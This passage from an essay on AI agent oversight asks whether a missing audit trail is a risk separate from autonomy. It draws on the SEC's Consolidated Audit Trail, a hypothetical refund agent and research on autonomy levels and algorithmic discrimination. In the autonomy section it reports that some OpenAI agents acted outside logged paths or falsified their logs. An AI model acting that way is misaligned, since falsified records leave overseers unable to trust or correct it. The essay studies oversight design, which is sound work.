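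Regulators took a long time to reach that conclusion. Thomases, in *A Step in the Right Direction*, describes a four-month job in which dozens of regulators had to combine separate audit trails from the exchanges and from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. Some of the data didn't match, and some was inaccurate or inaccessible. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012), Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said these shortcomings made it impractical to follow orders as brokers split them up and sent them to different markets.

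The SEC left automated trading in place. Markets Media's *Regulation and Exchange Technology Putting Up Guardrails* notes that the SEC did ban some practices in direct response to the crash. One was the stub quote, an offer to trade at a price so far from the market that no one expects it to be accepted. Another was "naked" sponsored access, which let traders send orders to an exchange under a broker's name without the broker checking them first.

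The SEC dealt with the missing record separately. On 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, it proposed a single database covering orders across the securities markets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Proposes Consolidated Audit Trail, Clears New Municipal Securities Rules* (2010). InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'* reported that Schapiro wanted regulators to receive, in real time, most of the data needed to reconstruct such a disruption, and the rest within days. On 11 July 2012, the SEC voted to require the database (SEC, 2012), but by then it had dropped real-time reporting and given firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report.

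The SEC's reasons are much like the reasons for logging an agent's actions. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* quotes the SEC calling its existing data "outdated and inadequate" for overseeing a highly automated market. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), its older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades. That makes it poorly suited to detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to create a false impression of demand. An agent's log has the same weakness if it omits blocked attempts.

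The Consolidated Audit Trail records when a firm receives, passes on, changes, cancels or executes an order. It then links the firms' separate identifiers into one history for each order, much as an investigator would follow a delegation chain across several companies.

On 1 August 2012, the day of Knight Capital's 45-minute trading disaster, the Federal Register published the SEC rule requiring a consolidated audit trail. The trail didn't exist yet, and it wouldn't have saved Knight anyway, because the data wouldn't have arrived until the next morning.

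### Sixteen years and $248 million

The trail took far longer to build than anyone would have wanted. The SEC approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully running only in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. It also cost much more than the SEC had estimated, mainly because it had to handle much more data:

| | SEC's expectation in 2016 | What happened |
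|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Cost a year | $55.8 million | Over $248 million in the original 2025 budget |
| Cost per million records | About $3.80 | About $1.60 |

Each record was therefore cheaper than expected, but there were about ten times as many. A shop planning a log for its agent could make the same mistake by budgeting for today's number of tool calls.

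In July 2025 a federal court invalidated the plan for funding the trail but put its decision on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC has since cut the trail back. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the exchanges may now delete data more than three years old. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

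In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether regulators need the trail at all, and it seems to have decided that they do. On 20 November it proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the trail itself with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says that control would pass from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC, and that comments are due by 25 January 2027. Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could still disagree by a tenth of a second, so the trail wouldn't always show whose order came first.

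This history is decent evidence that regulators saw the missing record as a problem distinct from automation, since they addressed it with a separate rule and still want the data despite the expense. It is weaker evidence that they were right to see it that way. They worked out the cause of the crash in four months without the audit trail, and automated trading continued for fourteen years before the trail was complete. Nobody can measure the harm done by its absence, because those years can't be rerun with the trail in place. The bans on stub quotes and unchecked access may have done more to prevent another crash.

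### The trail only matters because of the harm

A sceptic can argue that a missing log only affects how bad the harms of autonomy are, and isn't a separate risk. If the refund agent never made a mistake, no injured customer would need its log. On this view, a risk assessment that lists both "wrongly refuses claims" and "can't show why" counts the same injured customers twice.

The warning about double counting is fair, and anyone adding up the expected harm should include the 18 extra incidents only once. But the shop can add a trail without hiring a reviewer, which is a good practical reason to list the trail separately. Similarly, a smoke alarm matters only because of fires, yet a building without one is more dangerous than an identical building that has one, and the owner can install an alarm without making a fire any less likely. The warranty trial also shows that a record can be worth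 having when no harm has occurred.

The sceptic is right that records can cost more than they save, so a minimal log can be reasonable when the stakes are low. If a trail prevents 18 wrong refusals of $40 each per fault, it saves customers $720 per fault, or $7,200 a year with ten such faults. That wouldn't justify spending $50,000 a year on records for this purpose alone.

### Acts that no record can undo

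*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm from 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then checked one warning system against another and found that there was no attack. If the computers had been able to launch a response by themselves, a complete and tamper-evident log of their reasons would not have prevented the launch.

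The recurrence formula starts counting at the first incident, so it doesn't help where one incident is already too many. There is no good answer to this problem. Records of false alarms and near misses can help people prevent the first disaster, but only if somebody studies them in time, and they can't replace a person who can refuse to launch.

Most irreversible acts are smaller and can happen again. The shop can't take back an email that disclosed a customer's data, but if it finds out why the agent sent the email, it can protect the next customer.

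### Records that nobody acts on

Knight already had 97 warning emails, Anthropic had its January transcripts and OpenAI had its alert of 27 June, but none of this evidence prevented anything.

In the recurrence calculation, a log that nobody reads leaves the chance of a repair at 0.05 and adds the cost of storage. It could even do harm if a manager treats its existence as a reason to remove the reviewer. This is probably the most damaging objection in practice, because many real logs go unread.

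Even if nobody reads a record at the time, somebody can still search it later, as Anthropic eventually did. This helps victims somewhat, but much less than having 2 incidents instead of 20. A buyer who wants the larger benefit should ask who reads the log, how often, and what that person is allowed to switch off.

### Logging as surveillance

A good record of what a system did often also records what people did. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group that has long opposed the Consolidated Audit Trail's data collection, called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has asked how it could stop someone at the agency or an exchange from using the trail to target a person out of personal, competitive or political animus. Mitchell and colleagues write that keeping an AI agent's behaviour consistent will probably mean recording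 and comparing its interactions, which brings its own risks of surveillance.

The original plan for the trail called for collecting social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. The SEC has removed all of these in stages. The trail now gives each customer a code, so a regulator can follow one customer's trading across several brokers without knowing who she is. To find out, the regulator has to send a separate request to her broker, which has ten business days to answer.

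Using codes instead of names works for share trading because spoofing looks the same whoever does it. The refund shop could use codes too, but nobody could tell from a log without names that an agent refuses people with foreign-looking names. The shop would have to store the names separately, restrict who can open them, and log each access. Its staff also have reason to object, because a log of how long each claim was on a reviewer's screen times her work all day, even though it could protect her from unfair blame.

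Recording creates its own risk, and a shop that records everything and keeps it forever may be more dangerous than one that keeps a modest log. This is a strong reason to limit what goes into the log, who can read it and how long the shop keeps it. It is a weaker reason to have no log at all, since the shop already needs a customer's name and order to refund her.

### Evidence from algorithms and from minds

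*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that discrimination can be easier to investigate when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone. People who discriminate can hide their reasons or be unaware of them, so a court may have little evidence of why a manager rejected a job applicant. The builders of an algorithm have to choose what outcome it should predict, what information it may use and how to train it. With the right legal requirements in place, an investigator can examine each of those choices.

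Suppose the shop builds a program to predict which claims are fraudulent. If the builders train it on claims that staff refused in the past, it may learn the staff's prejudices. They could instead train it on claims that later proved false, but those could also be skewed if staff mostly investigated certain kinds of customer. An investigator who has the data can train the program both ways and compare the refusals, but can't retrain a clerk from scratch to find out where her suspicions came from.

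This seriously challenges the habit of treating human review as the safe option. An unreviewed agent with a good record of its actions may be easier to hold to account than a manager who approves refunds over the phone. But it also supports the idea that a missing record is dangerous in itself, because Kleinberg and his co-authors say the advantage depends on access to the data and the design. If a shop throws those away, its program is as opaque as a human clerk, and a lawyer can't cross-examine the program.

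The argument also applies better to programs trained for a particular prediction than to general language models. A shop that rents a general model didn't choose the training data and probably can't see it, so an investigator would have to rely on the agent's inputs and on replaying its decisions.

### Avoiding full autonomy altogether

Mitchell and colleagues would start from autonomy. They describe five levels of agent, from a program that only displays a model's output to one that writes and runs new code. They then consider how rising autonomy affects each of fourteen values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. They find that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency, while the risks to privacy, safety and security simply grow. Their main reason is that guardrails cover only what people thought of when setting them, and an agent that can write its own code can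 create processes outside them.

They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". They favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They reasoned from a survey of published claims and products and didn't measure harm at each level of autonomy, so their work can't show how steeply the risk rises. But OpenAI's agents later did roughly what the four had warned about, to the company where they all worked.

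On this scale the refund agent isn't fully autonomous, even with no reviewer, because the shop decides which tools it has and the agent only chooses which to use and when. Mitchell and colleagues' position therefore doesn't settle whether the shop may let it run alone. But it does limit how far the record can be treated as a separate issue from autonomy. If the refund agent has five fixed tools, the shop can log every use of them. An agent that writes and runs its own code may be able to act outside the logged path or falsify the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Giving such an agent more autonomy also makes its record less trustworthy, and adding more logging that the agent can bypass or alter won't fix that.

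### How the two risks combine

Return to the gift fault, and suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong refusals before they take effect. Suppose also that each one, caught or not, gives the shop the same chance of a repair as before. The average number of customers harmed by the fault is then:

| | With a trail | Without a trail |
|---|---|---|
| **With a reviewer** | 1 | 10 |
| **Without a reviewer** | 2 | 20 |

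Removing the reviewer doubles the harm and removing the trail multiplies it by ten, whether or not the other safeguard is in place. The risks are separate in that sense, but their effects multiply, so the trail spares 9 customers when there is a reviewer and 18 when there isn't. A shop that removes its reviewer therefore has more reason to keep a trail.

These numbers make the trail look more useful than it is. If the reviewer caught 95% of the wrong refusals, and the trail raised the chance of a repair only from 0.05 to 0.1, the harm would be 0.5 with both, 1 with only the reviewer, 10 with only the trail and 20 with neither. The reviewer would then reduce harm far more than the trail. She may also remember the errors she catches and tell someone about them, which serves part of the trail's purpose.

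A missing record therefore adds its own risk when the harm could happen again or be put right, provided that somebody would read the record and have the power to act on it. The argument about incentives also requires that an outsider be able to obtain the record. The argument about extending an agent's powers requires the least, since it applies even to an agent that has never harmed anyone.

When an act can't be undone, the relevant risk is the chance of the first incident. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of publishing the shop's whole customer database, a reviewer who would catch half of such attempts lowers that chance to 0.5%, while a perfect audit trail leaves it at 1% until the first incident happens.
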